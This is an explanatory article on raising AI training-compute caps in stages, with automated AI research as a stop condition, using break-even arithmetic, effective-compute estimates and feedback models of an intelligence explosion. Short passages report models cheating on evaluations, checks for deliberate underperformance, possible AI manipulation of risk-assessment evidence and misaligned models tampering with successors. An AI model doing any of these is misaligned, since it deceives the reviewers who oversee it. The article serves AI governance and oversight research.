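# Automated AI research as a stop condition when compute limits are raised in stages

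## Staged compute escalation and the capability that would stop it

Staged compute escalation is a proposed way to restart the training of frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, after governments have halted it. Authorities would raise the limit on how much computation a developer may use to train a model. They would do so in fixed steps, with a safety review before each one. Under one proposed rule, the increases would stop if a review showed that a model could substantially speed up AI research. The worry is that progress could then continue without larger training runs, and faster than reviewers can follow. No such regime exists yet. The idea combines parts of draft international agreements, plans for domestic regulation and AI companies' safety policies.

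### What a cap on training compute limits

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

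Compute appeals to regulators because they can count it and because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

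A cap of this kind limits only one input to AI progress. The link between compute and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature, which is why some researchers cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) consider a FLOP figure a limited proxy for risk and want thresholds that combine several measures. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap would not pause AI development even if it were set below the compute in common use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models. The cap also does not restrict inference, the running of a model after training. This is usually deliberate, since it lets people keep using the AI they already have.

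### Ending a halt in steps

Finke calls whatever must hold before the limit goes up a "relaxation condition", and imagines a series of gradual increases, each with its own condition. There is little precedent for this. None of the nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties Finke looked at specified criteria for ending the whole treaty, and their exit clauses mostly covered a state that wants to leave early.

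One reason to raise the compute cap in stages is that chips can pile up during a halt, so lifting the cap all at once could cause a sudden jump in capabilities. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses how much leading laboratories could quickly increase capabilities if allowed to, mainly by scaling up training compute. Smaller steps also help reviewers, who have to design their tests using existing models. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, an online proposal that comes close to a full design for staged escalation, explicitly assumes that tests built around one generation of models remain valid for the next. That assumption becomes less reliable as the steps get larger.

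Under the proposal, the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run on 1 January, and companies start runs whose plans they have registered in advance. The regulator treats every model submitted by 30 June as if it had arrived on the same day, so a company gains no advantage by finishing in February. The regulator issues approvals on 31 December. If no model of the new size passes, it delays the next increase until one does.

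As a worked example, suppose that after a halt the authorities allow training runs of up to 10^26 FLOP. Each step multiplies the cap by 4, to 4 × 10^26, then 1.6 × 10^27, then 6.4 × 10^27. Before every step, reviewers spend six months examining the best models that developers have trained under the current cap. This review is called the gate, and the cap is raised only if the results are satisfactory.

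This regime is invented and its numbers are illustrative, but the starting cap falls within the range of real proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals with strict limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If reviews ran back to back, the cap could rise 16-fold in a year. In practice it would rise more slowly, because developers need time to train something worth reviewing.

### Effective compute

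Two developers can spend the same 10^26 FLOP and end up with very different models. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it improves as researchers find better architectures, training methods and data. Effective compute combines the two quantities:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

The first year of the invented regime is the base year, when efficiency equals 1 and a run at the cap has an effective compute of 10^26. Scher and colleagues rely on a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, better algorithms raise the effective compute of a 10^26 FLOP run to 3 × 10^26 after a year, without any reviewer's approval. If the developer has also passed one gate in that time, which raises the cap by a factor of 4,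 the effective compute of a run at the cap is 4 × 10^26 × 3, or 1.2 × 10^27.

A threefold yearly gain in efficiency is also the low end of the range. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Efficiency doesn't rise smoothly either. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues quote, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

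So even a well-run compute limit doesn't stop capability gains that come from better algorithms. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to prevent these gains by restricting algorithmic research as well as training. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* concedes that its plan does not directly regulate algorithmic progress, and expresses doubt that a regulator could recognise a new algorithmic advance when it appeared. If the size of these gains is known, a regime can perhaps allow for them when it sets its steps and reviews. The proposed rule about AI research is meant for cases where the gains suddenly get bigger.

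### What it means to automate AI research

AI researchers think of changes to a model or its training, write the code and run experiments, often by training smaller models. They then analyse the results and decide what to try next, including which experiments to run on scarce chips. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assumes that coding took about half of a researcher's time before AI tools arrived. This was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

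Experiments are hard to speed up through automation because they need hardware and time as well as thought. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on faster progress. One pointed out that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so adding a lot more brainpower would not speed up progress enormously.

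Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research in place of human researchers and engineers, to varying degrees. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude model was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with humans still supervising. In the same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under full automation, AI systems would also choose the research direction and run the whole cycle themselves. Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it as soon as AI gives any feedback on improving a model, while others reserve it for a fully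 autonomous process.

The share of tasks AI does reveals little about how much it speeds up work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique of one of Anthropic's productivity figures, warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be worth far less than having staff who work ten times as fast. People still need time to understand a problem well enough to tell the AI what to do.

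Two other quantities, researcher uplift and acceleration, are more useful but easy to confuse. Researcher uplift is how many times as much research labour a person supplies with AI help as without it. Acceleration is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to AI research. An uplift of 4 produces an acceleration of less than 4, because the extra labour has to share the same chips.

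Redwood Research roughly estimates that the pace of algorithmic research grows in proportion to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If labour quadruples and compute stays fixed, algorithmic research goes about 2.15 times as fast. But Redwood attributes only two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the remaining third to bigger training runs, which faster research does not enlarge. AI progress overall therefore speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

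The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also finds a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the estimate at about 1.3 or 2.1. Under staged escalation, the cap holds training runs at a fixed size between gates, so progress has to come from algorithms. The number that matters to reviewers is therefore closer to 2.15 than to 1.75.

The baseline for measuring acceleration also matters. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside assessment for which Anthropic had opened its internal data. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the main finding was that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is not an acceleration of 2 in the sense defined above, because it compares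 2026 with 2025, when AI was already helping.

### Why safeguards might not be enough

Most problems a gate could reveal have a remedy. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for AI developers, describes the usual sequence. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses, people analyse the problem and take precautions, and work resumes once the model reaches certain safety thresholds.

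Suppose reviewers find that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. To cause that harm, someone would have to use the model or steal it. The developer can restrict access, screen requests, train the model to refuse harmful ones, and protect its weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft. The reviewers then test the model again.

They may well not be satisfied. Finke describes one system that held up fairly well through 3,000 hours of attempts to extract harmful answers, with no tester succeeding on all ten test cases. In a later challenge open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The gate still works as intended in a case like that, because the developer leaves the model as it is and delays the next step while repairing the safeguards.

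Research ability differs from other dangerous capabilities because the most important user is the developer. Refusals and access controls do little when the company holding the model wants the research done, and protection against theft only keeps the ability from everyone else. Faster research also speeds up gains in algorithmic efficiency, which brings forward biological, cyber and any other dangerous capabilities together. If a reviewer clears a model's cyber skills in the second month of a review, that model may be outdated by the sixth.

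This is the case for making the finding a hard ceiling, which stops escalation even if the developer adds safeguards at the same gate. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) ranks the ability to automate AI research among the most dangerous an AI could have, but would let development continue behind very strong protections. These include security that can withstand attacks by a state, monitoring that keeps a misaligned model from tampering with its successors, outside approval of major decisions and a limit on how fast the company advances. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, that companies do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier. Under either proposal, research ability would be like other gate criteria, except that the measures required to pass would be unusually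 demanding.

Much of this disagreement is about whether outsiders can check what a company does with its own model. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise when a model is doing AI research. Barnett is far more pessimistic about controlling a model once it has been trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. This is a weakness of the compute ceiling too, because refusing the next increase does nothing about the model that triggered the refusal, which can already do research. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains such a model.

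The argument for a hard ceiling therefore depends on three claims, one of which is that a model with this ability can make substantial progress without more training compute. Barnett thinks it could do so through inference alone, and in a worked example from Forethought, effective compute grows 8-fold in a year while training compute stays constant. But if experiments are the bottleneck, as some researchers told Forethought, and they stay scarce, the ceiling may stop escalation because of a modest speed-up that the gates could have handled.

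It must also be true that progress of this kind can outpace review. Whether it can depends on how much changes in six months and on review steps that are hard to speed up, such as rerunning tests, getting approval from an outside body, and giving employees time to raise an alarm.

The remaining claim is that reviewers can detect the ability in time, but the early evidence is not comforting. Barnett concludes that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR reached that view in November, almost four months later, with far more access than an outside reviewer normally gets.

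## How faster research outruns a compute gate

Whether a six-month review is too slow depends on how much progress the developer makes in those six months. Under a compute cap, a developer would train a model at the permitted size and hand it to reviewers. It couldn't start a larger run during the review, but its researchers would keep finding better algorithms and data, so each new model of the same size would be stronger than the last. If the model under review were good at AI research, the developer could use it to speed up this work. With fast enough progress, the developer would gain as much capability during one review as the next compute step would have given it, without any reviewer having approved those gains.

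### The break-even rate

That speed depends on two features of the illustrative regime, the fourfold compute step and the six-month review. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^(m/12) in m months. Setting this equal to 4 gives the number of months a developer needs to gain one step's worth of effective compute without any extra training compute:

m = 12 × ln 4 / ln g

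If efficiency triples each year, m is about 15 months, and the review ends long before efficiency has added a step. If AI research runs twice as fast, the developer fits two years of progress into one, so efficiency grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 each year and m falls to 7.6 months. At four times the original speed, the yearly factor is 81 and m is 3.8 months, so efficiency adds a step well before the review ends.

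The break-even point is a fourfold gain in efficiency every six months, or 16-fold a year. That is about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline of threefold a year (ln 16 / ln 3). If efficiency grows any faster, by the time reviewers approve a model, the developer can already build one more than a full step stronger with the same training compute.

Halving the review to three months raises the break-even from 16-fold to 256-fold a year, and so does making each step 16-fold, but with less reliable tests.

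Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean. In its example, compute and efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold, and in a year at double speed it grows 81-fold. If compute still supplies a factor of 3 in that faster year, efficiency must supply the other 27. A cap would remove the compute part, but at that rate efficiency alone would deliver a step's worth of gains every five months. A company that has just doubled its overall rate of progress would therefore already be past this regime's break-even.

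### A better baseline than 3

The figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. Newer estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) merged 38 benchmarks into one scale and estimated about 6 times a year, though their results ran from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models they used for calibration. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and tries to include what developers gain after pre-training.

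| Yearly efficiency growth at the old pace | Months per fourfold step | Months per step at double speed | Acceleration at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15.1 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 6 times | 9.3 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

With a baseline of 10× per year, the regime barely works even before AI speeds up research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate, about 60×, but it measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. That rate matters more for companies catching up than for a developer at the frontier.

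A cap might also slow efficiency gains, which would make all these baselines too high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the progress measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that pay off more in larger runs. One was the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the transformer; the other was a better balance between model size and amount of data. In the experiments, Epoch AI notes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If runs stop growing, gains of this sort stop too. (They would return at the next gate, making an approved fourfold step worth more than a factor of 4.)

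This is a serious objection, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, which is a thousandth of the cap in the illustrative regime. Epoch AI also points out that models improved a lot in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, and attributes most of this to better data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that models would keep improving if total compute froze. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, they would improve at a bit more than half the usual pace. For a capped regime, a factor of 6 a year seems a reasonable working figure, with 3 and 10 as the low and high cases.

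Anthropic may already be past break-even. METR found a rough doubling of overall progress there, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

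Algorithms are only one input to overall progress, so they must have sped up by more than a factor of 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) suggests perhaps 2.5 to 3, which is roughly at or above every break-even in the table. If algorithms drive two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, the bottom of METR's interval implies an algorithmic speedup of about 1.45, which would outrun the gate only with the baseline of 10.

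### What the spare chips can do

The cap applies only to training, so chips that would have trained a bigger model can run the existing one instead. If that model can do research, running it on those chips adds research labour.

Suppose a developer has 10^26 FLOP to spare because it is not allowed to start a larger run. Its model has 10^12 active parameters, those used to produce each piece of output. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so each token takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP and the spare compute is enough for 5 × 10^13 tokens. If one AI worker produces 10 tokens a second around the clock, that is about 160,000 worker-years, or 320,000 AI workers running throughout a six-month review. In October 2025, all the frontier laboratories together had roughly 10,000 employees, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI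 deploy*.

Several of these assumptions could be off by a factor of 10:

- **Model size.** Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needed only 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At that cost the same budget would buy 3 to 20 times as many tokens.
- **Tokens per day of human work.** A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens on software tasks that would fill such a day. With 250 working days a year, the budget could be worth anything from 25,000 to 830,000 human worker-years.
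- **Use of the chips.** Epoch AI assumes that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. The example counts operations actually performed, so low utilisation means that the work takes longer or needs more chips.

Hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle, though. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10^25 FLOP a day to run its models in October 2025, so the whole example would take ten days at that rate. The same chips can also do more work over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make models about 3 times cheaper to run each year.

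The biggest omission is that 160,000 worker-years don't speed up research proportionally. They add little if the model can't do the research, and even capable workers need chips to test their ideas. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, breaking even takes about 2.2 times the old amount of research labour if the baseline is 6, and 5.4 times if it is 3. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress while compute grows as usual takes roughly 4 to 9 times as much labour. Redwood Research guesses about 5 times and thinks AI Futures Project's model implies about 8.

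These multiples describe researchers who do everything faster, which is different from having more researchers, so they aren't directly comparable to the 320,000 extra workers, even though they look tiny next to that number. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have given Anthropic the same speed-up. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page similarly says that the difficulty of dividing up research and combining the results could hold back even millions of AI workers.

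Experiments would probably become the scarce input. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run a million very fast AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. The gate can fail even if the extra research doesn't accelerate research further, because a single lasting increase in speed is enough.

### Improving a model after approval

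Approval at a gate applies to the model as it was when reviewers tested it. Afterwards the developer can give it better tools, let it reason for longer before answering, or fine-tune it (train it a little more on selected material). Better tools and longer reasoning use no training compute. Fine-tuning does, but training after the original run has generally needed much less compute than that run.

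Even so, estimates collected by Epoch AI put the gains from individual post-training improvements at 5 to 30 times in equivalent training compute, or 1.2 to 2.5 of the regime's steps. The first reasoning models, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, gained the equivalent of about 10 times as much training compute, or 1.7 steps, on some science and mathematics benchmarks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows more than 10-fold a year from pre-training alone and more than 30-fold with post-training included. Developers can also focus on post-training instead of building a larger model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

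The 10-times baseline already tries to count these gains. They matter here because they improve a model that has already passed review. A regulator could require a new review after every significant change, but a developer may make such changes every few weeks. Alternatively, reviewers could test each model with the best tools and prompting methods available and leave a margin for later improvements, but they would have to guess its size. In early 2024, for example, no reviewer could have tested a model with reasoning methods that developers had yet to introduce. Ho and colleagues find that frontier progress was almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and they link the speedup to reasoning models.

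### Why reviews take months

Reviewers have to build tests that are hard enough for the new model, run them, and check whether it cheated or held back. Then people have to agree on what the results mean, which can take as long as the testing.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. The staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion partly because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. The delay therefore helped to settle the matter, which is a problem for anyone hoping to shorten reviews.

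METR's later study of acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks and about 15 staff interviews, even though it covered only one company, which cooperated. With the working baseline of sixfold growth a year and research at double speed, efficiency more than doubles in 11 weeks, which is about half a step. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations, and a gate would need someone to settle such disputes before a deadline. Detecting acceleration from benchmark trends is no quicker. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, detecting a doubling in the speed of progress took two to three months, and the method raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs with no acceleration.

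One reply is that reviewers will have AI as well, and it has some merit. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning, caught many cases of cheating, and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR warns in the same report that extending the approach to more capable models will take considerable work.

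Suppose AI makes half of a six-month review 10 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, which consists of human judgement, outside approval and waiting for answers. The review then takes 3.3 months. With a baseline of 6, the acceleration needed to outrun it rises from about 1.5 to 2.8. Even if AI did its half instantly, that threshold would only reach 3.1. Research has bottlenecks too, and if experiments slow it down more than human judgement slows the reviewers, the gate might hold.

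The best AI available to help reviewers may well be the model under review. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate research, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Its policy therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at that point, including carefully checking whether AI systems have tampered with it. Reviewers could use an older model they have more reason to trust, but it would be slower. Either way, checking the AI's work takes up part of the time it saves.

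### Limits on more than training

Regulators could instead lower the cap as efficiency rises. To keep effective compute constant with efficiency growing 6 times a year, they would have to divide the cap by 6 every year. If research ran twice as fast, they would have to divide it by 36, taking it from 10^26 to below 3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year. The cap would then fall in stages instead of rising, and lowering it would not affect models that developers had already trained.

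Faster research would also require monitoring ever smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which efficiency grows 3 times a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 needs only about 1,000 two years later. If efficiency grew 36 times a year, the model would need about 8 chips after the same two years. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let anyone own up to 16 outside monitored facilities, so the monitoring regime would fail if the new methods leaked.

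A limit on experiment compute restricts the input that AI labour can't replace. In Redwood Research's formula, cutting experiment compute to a tenth slows algorithmic research by a factor of 2.8, enough to cancel a 6.6-fold increase in labour. But many past innovations would have been possible under a strict limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations behind two leading open models. A cap at GPT-2's training compute, or at 8 H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of them. The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and a quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute.

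Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers published, leaving out failed attempts and everything closed laboratories kept secret, so the true compute requirements may have been higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The compute behind a typical innovation has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and if that trend continues, a limit of around 10^24 FLOP would start to constrain research by 2028. Such a limit could be a monthly allowance, enforced through cloud providers or counters built into the chips. It would hold back beneficial research as well as dangerous research, and someone would have to decide whether a safety experiment counts against the allowance.

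Limiting how developers run their models would cut off the AI labour directly. In Barnett's 2026 analysis, monitors could either look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Looking for forbidden work is difficult because much AI research looks like ordinary programming, so monitors might need to see much of what customers are doing. Verifying the model is less intrusive, but it doesn't help if the approved model is doing the research. Restrictions on human researchers, which regulators could check through regular interviews, also lose much of their effect once AI does the work.

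Any limit on running models must also cover small clusters, since a frontier model can run on a few chips. If states didn't trust the monitoring, the last resort would be to switch chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm they were off. That would mean giving up the everyday use of AI that a cap on training alone is meant to protect.

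## Whether automated research feeds on itself when compute is capped

The break-even arithmetic assumes a one-time boost from AI, such as research doubling in speed and then staying at that speed. But if better AI also does better research, the speed could keep rising. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, writing that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

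*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion and argues that it doesn't follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and research may run short of something clever machines can't supply, such as chips for experiments. A compute cap is a further obstacle, because the developer can't train anything larger.

### The feedback equation

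Let A be algorithmic efficiency and S the total research effort that has gone into improving it, with both equal to 1 at the start. Economists who study this question usually assume a relationship of the form

A = S^r

The exponent r is the return to research. Each time total effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the supply of labour is proportional to A. Effort then accumulates at the rate

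dS/dt = k × A = k × S^r

where k is a constant. Efficiency doubles whenever S grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Rearranging the equation gives dt = dS / (k × S^r), and integrating over one doubling gives a time proportional to S₀^(1−r), where S₀ is the total effort at the moment the doubling begins. The next doubling begins with 2^(1/r) times as much effort behind it, so it takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long.

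Whether automated research feeds on itself depends on whether r is above or below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two months, slightly less than it would take if research ran at double speed from the working baseline of six months. Two doublings equal one fourfold compute step in the illustrative regime.

| r | Length of each doubling | Months for the first four compute steps' worth | Efficiency gain in the first year |
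|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 4.4, 6.2, 8.8, 12.4 | 21-fold |
| 1 | The same as the last | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 64-fold |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 3.8, 3.0, 2.4, 1.9 | 590-fold |

With r at 0.8, the developer outruns a six-month review only once. With r at 1, it outruns every review by the same amount. With r at 1.2, its lead keeps growing, and after about 18 months the formula gives infinite efficiency, which is impossible because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a chip. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) handle this by letting r fall to zero as software approaches its limit, which they guess lies 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

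Their version of the formula also has an extra exponent, p, which makes each doubling take 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the last. With p equal to 1, this is the formula above. A smaller p accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and for labour being only one input to research. Their median assumptions put p at 0.3, so at r = 1.2 each doubling is 3% shorter than the last instead of 11%. Doublings still get shorter when r is above 1 and longer when it is below 1, but the change is more gradual.

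### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses annual growth of about 2.5 times for efficiency and about 2.4 times for laboratory staff. Dividing their logarithms, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an r of 1.07.

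Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes the same comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI has published two sets of estimates. One comes from the work behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and the other from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli collects the results:

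| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

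Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include it. The figures also don't all measure quite the same thing. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is the end of a chain of adjustments, several of which are judgement calls:

- They start from an Epoch AI estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision.
- They double it to 2.8, because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper.
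- They raise it to 4 for improvements after pre-training.
- They cut it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer be growing.
- They cut it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger hardware, and with it new methods to discover.
- They cut it to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software matures.

The two cuts for compute matter most. A cap on the size of training runs fixes the scale at which researchers can work, but a developer can still buy more chips for experiments. If experiment compute kept growing, the cut from 4 to 3 would be unnecessary and the same calculation would give about 1.6.

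Tadepalli also doubts that a single number is enough. If AI does some research tasks very cheaply, people still have to do the rest, and those tasks limit the overall speed of research. For the loop to sustain itself, the cost of running AI must fall fast enough and the share of tasks it can do must grow fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the growth in that share from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before.

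In simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Nearly half the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency growth, which also made the break-even rate hard to estimate. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The economic model also leaves out experiment compute, the constraint that most sceptics think would break the feedback loop.

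### Whether chips hold back the loop

Dividing software progress by growth in the number of researchers credits them with all the progress that came from extra chips. Laboratories have expanded their computing power even faster than their staff. Ho and Whitfill find that if compute accounts for about two thirds of research output, the return to labour alone is about a third of the raw figure, which puts it below 1. Their estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to about 0.6.

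That correction uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, the form that Redwood Research's formula also takes, in which research output is

F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights, 100 times as much labour gives 10 times as much research. The gains shrink but never stop. A constant-elasticity function is more general:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

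Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. With weights still equal and compute fixed, the same 100-fold increase in labour raises research output 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, that increase doesn't double output, and no larger increase would either.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, labour alone can eventually sustain research, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ equals 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already accounts for labour's weight, so it only has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that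 case human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other should shift its spending heavily towards compute. They estimate σ at 2.58, well above 1, when they count research compute in raw operations, but at −0.10 when they count it in near-frontier experiments. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

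The same purchases can support both results, depending on whether compute is priced by the unit or by the experiment. Compute became much cheaper over the decade and laboratories bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But frontier models also grew, so the price of an experiment close to frontier size rose faster than wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on such experiments even as the price rose, as buyers do when they have no good substitute.

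I wouldn't put much weight on either number, and neither do Whitfill and Wu.

Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI's final training runs that year used only 10% of its research and development compute and that experiments used the rest. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio has changed a lot, their second estimate could be badly wrong. Their first estimate is fragile too, because a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, below the critical threshold.

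If near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, a cap on training makes it less severe. The number of these experiments a developer can run is roughly its research compute divided by the size of a frontier run. Normally both grow together, but until the cap is raised, only research compute grows. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a spare 10^26 FLOP is enough for 100 experiments at a hundredth of the cap. Limiting only training therefore weakens one of the main reasons to expect the feedback loop to die out.

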